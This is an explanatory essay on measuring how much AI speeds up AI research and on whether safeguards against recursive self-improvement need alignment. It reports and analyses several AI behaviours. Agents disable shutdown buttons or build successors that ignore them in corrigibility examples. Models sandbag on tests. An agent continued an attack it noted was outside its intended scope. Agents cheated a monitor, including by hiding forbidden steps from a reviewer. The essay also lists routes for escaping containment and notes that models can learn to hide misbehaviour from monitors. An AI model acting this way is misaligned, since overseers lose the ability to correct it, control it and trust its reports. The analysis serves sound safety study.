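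Developers can avoid a ceiling by combining many tests into an index, as Anthropic does, and adding harder ones over time. The result then depends on which tests they add. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, a model that improved mainly at coding would appear to accelerate more on Anthropic's index. Todd prefers Anthropic's index for judging self-improvement, because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop.

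A hard test can still mislead if the model recognises it as a test, as models increasingly do. The model might then behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse to hide an ability. Hiding an ability is the more serious problem for a threshold based on research skill. A low score normally means that the model cannot do the task, but it could also mean that the model chose not to.

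A model can also have abilities that nobody has drawn out. A test shows what a model did with particular instructions, tools and computing power, so it sets a minimum on what the model can do. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came from its scaffold alone, so a developer who had tested only the first scaffold would have badly underestimated the model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, estimates that companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times the computing power available to ordinary users. If a company tests a model with little computing power and then gives it much more for research, the test may be a poor guide to what the model can do in that research.

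### Asking researchers how much faster they are

The simplest way to measure *uplift*, or how much more productive AI makes people, is to ask them. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regarded the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

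In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

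The trial's results are now mostly out of date as a measure of AI, because most of the developers were using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which much better models have since replaced. The trial is still useful as evidence about people, since the developers were experts working on familiar projects and were wrong even about whether AI was helping or hindering them.

METR began a second study that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so those people and tasks dropped out of the experiment. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks five times faster and does nothing for the rest. If the developer keeps the first half out of the trial, METR will measure no speed-up. METR therefore warned that the true effect could be much higher among the people and tasks it had lost, and started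 to redesign the study. Random assignment is the best way to measure how much AI helps, but it becomes harder to use as AI improves and developers grow less willing to work without it.

More precise questions might improve the answers. In March 2026, the median respondent in one of Anthropic's own surveys said AI had quadrupled their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests asking whether the company would be just as happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, both in meetings and at their desks. The essay says a speed-up of that size is very unlikely. The comparison is useful because it makes people count the parts of their job that AI has not changed.

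### From more code to more research

*Amdahl's law*, from computer science, shows how much those unchanged parts limit the overall speedup. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding, and AI makes coding eight times faster. The coding now takes half an hour and the rest still takes four hours, so the same work takes four and a half hours, making research about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, research would only be twice as fast.

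Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa concluded that the researchers' total output had probably more than doubled, although applying Amdahl's law to the code figure might seem to give a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

The figures differ because writing eight times as much code is not the same as coding eight times faster. Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, so a researcher who finishes twice as many projects writes only twice as much code. If Anthropic's researchers had worked that way, their code output could at most have doubled. It rose eightfold, so their work must have changed, presumably because writing code took less effort and new kinds of work became worthwhile, such as running an extra experiment instead of debating whether it was needed.

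Kwa estimated the value of this change with a *production function*, a formula economists use to relate output to inputs. If researchers used to split their time equally between coding and other work, the simplest version multiplies the amount of code by the amount of other work and takes the square root to get research output. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The formula allows for diminishing returns, since doubling the code alone would give only about 1.4 times as much research.

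This version assumes a particular value for how easily code can replace other work, but nobody knows the true value. Kwa therefore tried a range of values for this *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is low when each kind of work is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes, and high when one can easily replace the other. For each value, he calculated how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times as much code.

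| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Total research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column barely changes because two effects almost cancel out. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have made coding extremely fast to explain the eightfold increase in code output. A smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend nearly all their time on it. The effects cancel most closely when code output has risen about 7.4-fold (*e*², where *e* is about 2.718), which happens to be near the real figure.

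Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. At a middle value of 1.83, the real increase in code would be about 4.4-fold. Kwa's more detailed model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, would then give an overall gain of 1.84-fold to 2.08-fold.

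Researchers may also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw a diagram of a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics to check a single result. The formula assumes that people divide their time in whatever way helps research most, but some may write more code because doing it with AI is fun. The estimate could also be too low, because Kwa counted AI's help only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times faster, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which seems reasonable as a guess but too dependent on the quality of the code to serve as a measurement.

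When researchers become more productive, a company's progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to the power 0.45. If researchers produce 2.83 times as much, progress is only about 1.8 times as fast (2.83⁰·⁵⁵), which is consistent with Anthropic's view in August that AI had not doubled the pace. On this formula, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before the pace doubled. If the company also had eight times as much computing power by then, its total progress would be about five times as fast, although growth in computing power does not count towards Anthropic's threshold.

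### When the estimate straddles the trigger

Under a simplified rule, stronger safeguards would start when progress reaches twice its earlier rate. METR's best estimate was 1.9 times that rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so no one could tell from the data whether Anthropic had reached the trigger. Anyone applying the rule would also have to decide how to handle this uncertainty.

Three companies with the same data and the same written trigger of 2 could act at very different times. The first might act when its best estimate of the rate reached 2, and METR's figure falls just short of that. The second might wait until it was confident that the true rate was above 2, which would require the whole interval to be above 2. If the interval kept the same proportions, the best estimate would first have to reach about 2.5. The third, more cautious company might act unless it was confident that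 the rate was still below 2, so it would already have acted when the best estimate was about 1.4.

Getting a much more precise estimate would take a long time, because halving the width of an uncertainty interval usually takes about four times as much data, and each new model adds only one point to the trend. At the current pace, a company that collected results for another year would make almost two years' worth of progress in that time.

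The estimate is also an average over the past year. If the pace had risen steadily during that year from its old level to 2.8 times that level, the average would be 1.9. The company would then have passed the trigger months earlier, while its best estimate was still below the trigger.

Whether to act early depends on how much harm a mistake in each direction would do. Suppose a company takes METR's interval to mean a 40 percent chance that it has reached the trigger. Waiting then carries a 40 percent chance of lacking a safeguard it needs, while acting carries a 60 percent chance of adopting one too early. Acting is better if a missing safeguard would do more than one and a half times as much harm as an unnecessary one (0.6 ÷ 0.4). Better logs and an extra review easily meet this condition when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Stopping development would do the most to hold back self-improvement,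 but it costs a company far more, especially if its competitors continue, so this is the safeguard companies have the strongest incentive to delay while the measurements remain unclear.

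## Whether a safeguard that works would be solved alignment

A company that installs its safeguards in time still needs them to work. According to premise 4, a safeguard works against a system more capable than its designers only if the system does not want to defeat it, and producing such a system is the unsolved problem of alignment. This assumes that leaving a safeguard alone is the same as being aligned. If the two are different, developers might be able to restrain self-improvement without solving alignment first.

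### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky states the premise in one paragraph of a 2016 encyclopedia entry, *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement*. He argues that the first very advanced systems should not improve themselves as fast as they can, because if a system's ability jumps after its developers have trained and tested it, the tests no longer describe the system people are using.

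The convergence argument, however, implies that such a system has a reason to improve itself. Developers could block this, for instance by denying the system access to its own code, but it would still have that reason and would look for a way round the block. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who wants to limit a system's abilities must find a way to remove the incentive. Otherwise, developers are relying entirely on a safeguard that the system has a reason to defeat.

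The entry relies on a design rule called the *nonadversarial principle*, which says that an AI and its operators should never come into conflict. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, a page on a reference website about AI alignment, describes an advanced AI as a search through possible plans. If developers disconnect its computer from the internet while getting online would still serve the AI's goals, they are relying on that search to find no way to connect. They have to think of every route in advance, because the AI needs only one that they missed. The routes people have already thought of include manipulating its memory to produce mobile phone signals and persuading an operator to connect it.

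The rule still allows developers to disconnect the computer as a fallback. Arbital compares this to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts down, even though they design the reactor to prevent a meltdown.

Removing an incentive is difficult because it tends to return in another form. Arbital shows this with the example of an off switch on an AI whose goal is to fetch coffee. If the developers make the AI want to have the switch, it will want nobody to press it. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever people want that, it will want people not to want the switch pressed. If they make it want to shut down after someone presses the switch, it may first build another agent to fetch the coffee. An AI could get around limits on self-improvement in similar ways. A system forbidden to change its own weights could train a new model, and one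 forbidden to train models could give its developers an idea for a better training method.

Yudkowsky also uses the *Omni Test*, which asks what an AI would do if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be a disaster, developers should treat this as a bug, however weak the AI is now. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* gives the hypothetical example of NASA discovering that a certain alignment of four planets would crash its software and blow up a rocket's engines. NASA would fix the bug even if no such alignment were due for a century.

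A system fails the test if its safety depends on programmers noticing a sudden gain in ability and pausing the system, because the gain might come faster than they can react. Arbital proposes that the system itself detect any unchecked gain and pause until a programmer approves it. This would be a good safeguard against ignorance, since people would not have to notice the gain. But the system would have to measure its own abilities, which developers already find hard to do from outside, and report them honestly.

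The Omni Test may be too strict. A commenter on the page about systems made of several parts argued that a design need not be safe at every difference in power if its designers can say fairly precisely what difference is small enough to be safe. Engineers similarly build a bridge for a known maximum load. The comparison works for a small model whose limits people understand, but much less well for the newest models, whose abilities developers struggle to measure.

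There is already some evidence that agents look for ways round a block. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope its developers intended, but also that the task was otherwise impossible and that other agents were taking part, and it decided to continue. Trying to finish a task can therefore be enough to make an agent treat a limit as an obstacle, even without a drive to improve itself.

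But Yudkowsky's argument requires less than full alignment. A system with no interest in becoming more capable could still have goals that nobody intended. The entry supports the claim that a safeguard needs the system's cooperation, but not the claim that only an aligned system would cooperate.

### A mathematical off switch

Corrigibility is the best-studied form of such cooperation. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires a corrigible agent to tolerate or assist attempts to change it or turn it off, and not to manipulate or deceive its programmers. The agent should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must preserve people's ability to correct it even when it changes itself or builds new agents.

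They tried to meet these requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises expected utility, and has one utility function for its normal work and another that rewards it for shutting down after someone presses the button. The size of the shutdown reward is difficult to set.

Suppose the agent values finishing its work at 100 and being shut down at 0, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent can expect 50 if it leaves the button alone. If disabling the button reduces the value of its work by 10, it can expect 90 by doing so, so it disables the button. Raising the shutdown reward to 200 would make the agent want someone to press the button, and it might misbehave to make that happen. A reward of exactly 100 works until the agent's prospects change. If its work becomes worth 300, it again has a reason to disable the button.

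*Utility indifference*, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, solves this by adjusting the agent's reward when someone presses the button. For each action, the adjustment makes the agent's expected utility the same as if nobody had pressed it. In the example, leaving the button alone is then worth 100 whether or not someone presses it, and disabling it is worth 90 either way, so the agent leaves it alone. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and will not give up even a small amount of utility to change the chance of a press.

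The technique fails when the agent builds a successor. Suppose the agent can build a successor that obeys the button or one that ignores it, and the one that ignores it takes slightly fewer resources to build.

| | Successor obeys the button | Successor ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses it | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if someone presses it | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 99 | 1,100 |
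| Value if someone presses it, after compensation | 99 | 100 |

The agent builds the successor that ignores the button. This successor has a terrible shutdown score, but the compensation cancels that out. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent makes this choice no matter how small the saving or how bad the score.

This flaw is especially serious for recursive self-improvement. The original agent still obeys its own button, so its developers could test the button and find that it works, but still have no working button for the next generation.

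The same calculation also makes the agent respond strangely to bad news. In an example by Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could also build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button if the coin lands tails. It judges each plan only by what happens if the button stays unpressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. A more powerful agent without access to its button might threaten to do damage after any disappointment so that people would press the button.

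Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes several attempts to repair the technique, all flawed, and calls the task an open problem. Later theorists found designs that meet versions of the requirements, but only under restrictive assumptions about the agent and its world. Soares and colleagues also point out that the requirements conflict. An agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down, but one that put its work first would neglect that behaviour.

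Current models have no written utility function, so these proofs do not apply to them directly. Developers can train a model to accept shutdown, but it may not ensure that its successor does too unless the training also covers that. Similarly, in the experiments on self-changing agents, agents that improved at their tasks often lost safe habits that the process did not reward.

### Whether a safeguard needs alignment

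A weak system can be badly misaligned and still be easy to contain. If a chess program wanted faster chips, a locked server room would stop it, because it could not understand the lock or persuade anyone to open it. Soares and colleagues note that programmers can easily give a simple agent a working off switch. This becomes difficult when an agent is intelligent and independent enough to consider disabling the switch, manipulating its programmers or building another agent without a switch.

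Some learning programs accept interruption because of how they learn. According to Arbital, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied this in a program that uses a method called Q-learning. The program values each situation by the best next step available from it, so being interrupted does not teach it that the situation was bad, and it does not learn to avoid interruption. This works whether or not the program's goal is good. But Armstrong and Orseau assumed that the program could not reason about itself or change its own code, and a self-improving system can do both.

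Some safeguards therefore do not require alignment. This limits what premise 4 can show but does not refute it, because the premise is only about systems more capable than their designers. Self-improvement has to start from an existing system. If containment prevents that system from improving, self-improvement will not produce the stronger system that could have escaped.

This strategy depends on the system being weak at everything that could help it get past the safeguard. A model can be worse than people at planning research but better at breaking into computers, as OpenAI found when Astra reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. The people in charge must also keep the safeguard in place, even though they are usually developing the system because they want to use its abilities.

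### Whether alignment would be enough

A perfectly obedient system would still build a more capable successor if its developer underestimated the danger and ordered it to. In this case, alignment with the developer makes self-improvement easier.

An AI system aligned with humanity could still help to cause a disaster that neither it nor anyone else foresaw. It could refuse dangerous work only if it knew the work was dangerous, and it might be as ignorant of the risk as its developers. Großmann imagines that an AI system invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. As far as anyone knew then, it would have been doing what people wanted. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, people could call the system misaligned only with hindsight.

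Aligning AI with "humanity" is also difficult. Großmann argues that people's values conflict and change over time, and that AI systems may influence the values by which people later judge them. If people gradually became comfortable with AI making important decisions, a system might satisfy their new values by doing work they would once have forbidden. One possible response is to align AI with principles chosen through a fair process, but people would have to agree on what makes a process fair.

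A system that only gives advice poses a related problem, because people can carry out its ideas even if the system itself is harmless. Conitzer mentions the film *Contact*, in which aliens send plans for a device and people build it without understanding the science. A research team could do the same with an AI's design for a new model. The new model would not be safe just because the AI that designed it had no ambitions, so a safeguard would have to apply to what people may build.

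Partial progress on alignment could make dangerous self-improvement more likely. In Conitzer's game, two developers hold back when the expected damage *r* from each process is greater than the benefit of 1. If *r* is 1.2, neither starts and both get 0. If better alignment reduces *r* to 0.8, both start, and each suffers the damage from both processes. Each ends up with 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is worse than when the technology was more dangerous. They would be better off both starting than both holding back only if *r* fell below 0.5. This assumes that the developers know *r* and have no agreement to hold back.

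### How much cooperation a safeguard needs

Besides being fully aligned or corrigible, a system could cooperate usefully by refusing to work on successors, whatever else it wants or does.

Unlike corrigibility, such a refusal does not have to pass from each system to the next, because a system that refuses never builds a successor. Utility indifference fails at that step. The refusal would also protect people from a dangerous order that a developer gave out of ignorance, which a corrigible system would carry out, as long as the developer did not remove the refusal.

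Training an AI to refuse to work on a successor sounds easier than full alignment, and Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. But such work is hard to distinguish from ordinary programming, and a company that wants AI to speed up its research needs corrigibility rather than refusal.

How much cooperation people need depends on how the system compares with those guarding it:

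| The system's ability | What the safeguard needs from the system |
|---|---|
| Clearly weaker than its guards, including at hacking and persuasion | Nothing, if people keep it contained |
| About equal to its guards | Corrigibility or a reliable refusal, with containment and monitoring in case it fails |
| Much greater than its guards' | Corrigibility that extends to successors, or a refusal so broad that the system does not look for a way round it |
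| So great that people cannot judge which orders are safe | Full alignment, or a decision not to build the system |

In the third row, premise 4 is right that containment is not enough on its own, but wrong if "alignment" means full alignment. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky asks for something closer to corrigibility. The system should at least not mind a safety measure, and should want it if developers can achieve that without causing new problems.

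This distinction offers some hope, because tolerating an off switch is a much simpler aim than sharing human values. But the simpler problem is also unsolved, since nobody has shown how to make a system much more capable than people reliably corrigible.

### Holding out long enough to learn

A security engineer might object that a lock doesn't have to last forever. Manufacturers rate some safes by how many minutes they can resist a burglar with tools, and a few minutes are enough if guards are on their way. Similarly, developers could contain a new system for several months, study it, and use what they learn to make the next one safer.

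This works only if what researchers learn from one system applies to the next. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that developers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models less capable than people. Misbehaviour in these models is often easy to catch, because they state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. A method that works on them may fail on a system that does neither.

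Developers also cannot find out by trial and error whether a powerful system is safe. In most sciences, researchers correct a mistaken conclusion when a later experiment contradicts it. But developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe may release it before discovering the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore think some judgements about alignment have to be right the first time.

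Extra time could still help, even if, as their argument shows, it might not be enough. Developers could make each system only slightly more capable than one they had already studied. They could also use the time to improve computer security or reach an agreement with competitors, neither of which requires a discovery about alignment. But the delay has to apply to development too. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that models can do would roughly triple in half a year, so a safeguard tested at the start of that period would have to contain a much more capable system by the end.

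### Having AI do the alignment research

Many people at AI companies hope to use the time to do far more research than people could do alone. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) makes a detailed case for this. If AI speeds up work on capabilities while safety work still depends on a small number of slow human researchers, safety will fall behind.

Carlsmith therefore proposes building an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest. People may even be able to build the MVP but unable to reach aligned superintelligence without it.

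There is now evidence that AI can do part of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that get round their refusals. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the results. A separate program scored the models and disqualified any method that clearly damaged their general abilities.

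The best-scoring methods reduced all ten faults on a test that the agents had not seen, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. But the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

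The monitor also caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 recorded runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others created training data that imitated the test, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The agents cheated while trying to improve a model's alignment, which makes it harder to assume that an agent will be honest just because its task is about safety.

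Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure. The hardest part of alignment research is inferring from such measurements how a system will behave in situations that nobody has tested. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI could get this wrong without intending to deceive. Training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test for scheming a filename that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

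Combining many studies creates another danger, because they may share errors. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, and all fail when it is, the chance is 20 percent. Research by many copies of one model is especially likely to contain shared errors, because the copies have the same weights and training.

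Capability research is easier to check than alignment research. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader argued that developers can ultimately measure capability by objective results such as revenue, whereas judging alignment depends on fallible people. If so, AI may become able to automate capability research first, however hard companies work on automating alignment. Carlsmith accepts that the mainly conceptual parts of alignment research are hard to check. He hopes that AI can first do much of the experimental work, including experiments on how to check the conceptual parts.

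### The last piece of human work

Conitzer objects that building an AI to do all later alignment research is itself alignment work, and the last that people would do. Once that AI is running a self-improvement process without people, the combined system is either aligned or not, and people have no later chance to fix it. He considers one possible exception, an AI that simulates people so faithfully that consulting the simulations would amount to getting more human input. This is not feasible now, and an imperfect simulation would just be another learned model that people had to align.

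Carlsmith distinguishes an alignment MVP from a "hand-off", in which people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or sound. With an alignment MVP, automated researchers could do most of the research without interruption, while people check the results as they arrive and step in to correct any problems they find.

The two positions are compatible when improvement is slow enough for people to follow. The disagreement is about whether it would stay that slow. Conitzer expects that if the process takes off, people may be unable to keep up with its speed or understand the decisions, even if the AI tries to help them. His objection applies fully to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, where people have no part by definition. He still thinks automated alignment research would be better than nothing if someone started the process anyway.

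*Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes Carlsmith as warning that AI capable enough to help substantially would also be in a position to disempower people. Developers would therefore need substantial alignment before they could use it safely. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public test for whether a model is trustworthy enough to do safety research by itself, and of no agreement on what such a test should require.

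### Alignment and interpretability in late 2026

Developers have made models more obedient in ordinary use, but they cannot show that the models would stay obedient if they became much more capable. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks that models are becoming more aligned with each generation, but he said in January 2026 that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman, as Transformer reported. Jack Clark has warned that current techniques "may break under recursive self-improvement", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

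Good scores on safety tests are not enough to show that a safeguard has solved alignment. Großmann describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts about how safety tests work. The models then refused more harmful requests on those tests, which suggests that knowing about a test can improve a model's score without making it safer.

*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could provide better evidence. If researchers could see whether a system was looking for a way round its limits, they would not have to rely on its behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how hopes for this rose in 2023, when researchers found that particular combinations of artificial neurons seemed to represent particular concepts. By 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different maps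 of the same model, and many apparently clear concepts had turned out to be vague. Some researchers then stopped aiming for complete understanding. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described how his team had moved towards problems where it could test its progress with current models.

In autumn 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reported that neural networks may be much easier to understand than researchers had thought. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, he estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can be active) had one main function. Some OpenAI employees greeted this as a historic discovery, but many interpretability researchers reacted more calmly. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi considers the work important but does not think it shows that researchers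 will soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment.

If the finding holds up, it will help people identify the parts of a model, but they will still have to work out how billions of connections between those parts produce a plan. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes what a full solution would allow, including turning down the parts of a model that produce deception and watching for deception while the model works, but calls the field "very far from being solved".

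Even a good detector could lose its value if developers used it in training. Großmann cites research showing that when developers train a model against a monitor of its written reasoning, the model may learn to hide its misbehaviour. Training against a detector inside the network could have the same effect, so developers would need to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only to check the result.

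## Precautions that do not depend on knowing the risk

Some precautions for AI take effect at a routine step in development, such as the end of a training run, so nobody has to show first that a particular model is dangerous. The port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, took a similar approach to plague in 1377, when it began making travellers from affected areas spend a month in isolation before they entered the city. The rule applied even to people who seemed healthy, because officials could not tell who carried the disease.

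### Waiting before a new model does research

A waiting period keeps a new model out of AI research for a fixed time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During the wait, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026).

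*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed version. During training, the developer would regularly save copies of the model and send an outside auditor a *hash* of each one, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. For the next 10 days, the developer could use that copy only for safety testing, though lawmakers might later raise the period to 90 days. Training could continue in the meantime, because banning it would encourage developers to save fewer copies for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one copy early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

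The rule would apply to a model that was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its waiting period. Someone would still have to decide what counts as "substantially", but a developer could not avoid the rule indefinitely by improving its models in small steps, because the small gains would eventually add up to a substantial one.

A fixed wait reveals a fault only if the fault shows up during the wait. annawang notes that short tests are more likely to miss problems that involve memory, long tasks or large groups of agents. The customer service agent that behaved well for about 50 rounds before its safety collapsed might have passed a short test. The wait also ends automatically, so a rule that sets only a number of days would let a company use a model even after testers had found something wrong with it.

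### Anthropic's delay and what it buys

Anthropic has tried two such precautions. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Diario TI reports that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

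In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group used a mathematical model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, to compare when the capabilities would arrive with and without the delay. The forecasters think the estimate is slightly too low.

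The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed. As a simplified example, if a six-week delay holds back a model that would make research 6 percent faster than the current one does, researchers spend 42 days on what they could have done in 39.6 days with the new model, so they lose about 2.4 days. If the new model would make research 50 percent faster, they would lose 14 days. The same delay therefore slows research more once AI does more of the work.

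This also helps explain why Lifland expects more from a waiting period that applies to every new model:

| Length of wait | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. The delay can be longer than the wait because slower research postpones the next model, which then has to wait as well.

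In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time, and Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little.

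All these estimates rely on a model built by forecasters who predicted, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If AI contributes less to research than they assume, keeping a new model out of research would delay progress even less, but delay would also be less necessary. The estimates also measure only time, and a six-week delay that led Anthropic to fix a serious security weakness would be worth more than three days.

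Outsiders cannot easily check that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had delayed pre-training by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another weakness of the 14-day wait is that Anthropic decides which work is exempt as safety research.

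Developers could also slow training by limiting the computing power they use for AI research, which Lifland prefers. Amodei would instead block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A computing limit is easier to apply when nobody knows where the danger begins, because it does not require assessing a model.

### Evaluators who are already there

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

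Evaluators working inside an AI company can look for risks without waiting for a warning sign. They could notice risks that busy staff had stopped seeing, and could confirm when a delayed training run began. But thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic but could publish little of the evidence, which suggests that access alone is not enough to inform the public.

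Evaluators invited by a company can report a problem, but they cannot make the company stop. Amodei has proposed that the law require every frontier company to admit evaluators, and that the government be able to block dangerous training or internal use. An evaluator's report would then reach someone with the power to act on it.

### Fourteen indicators of automation

Compulsory reporting is another precaution that can run on a fixed schedule. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it.

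| Source of the data | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misalignment; how much less computing power a given result takes each year |
| Surveys | Staff views on how much AI helps; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work, by level of human review; attempts by AI to subvert research |
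| Company records | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

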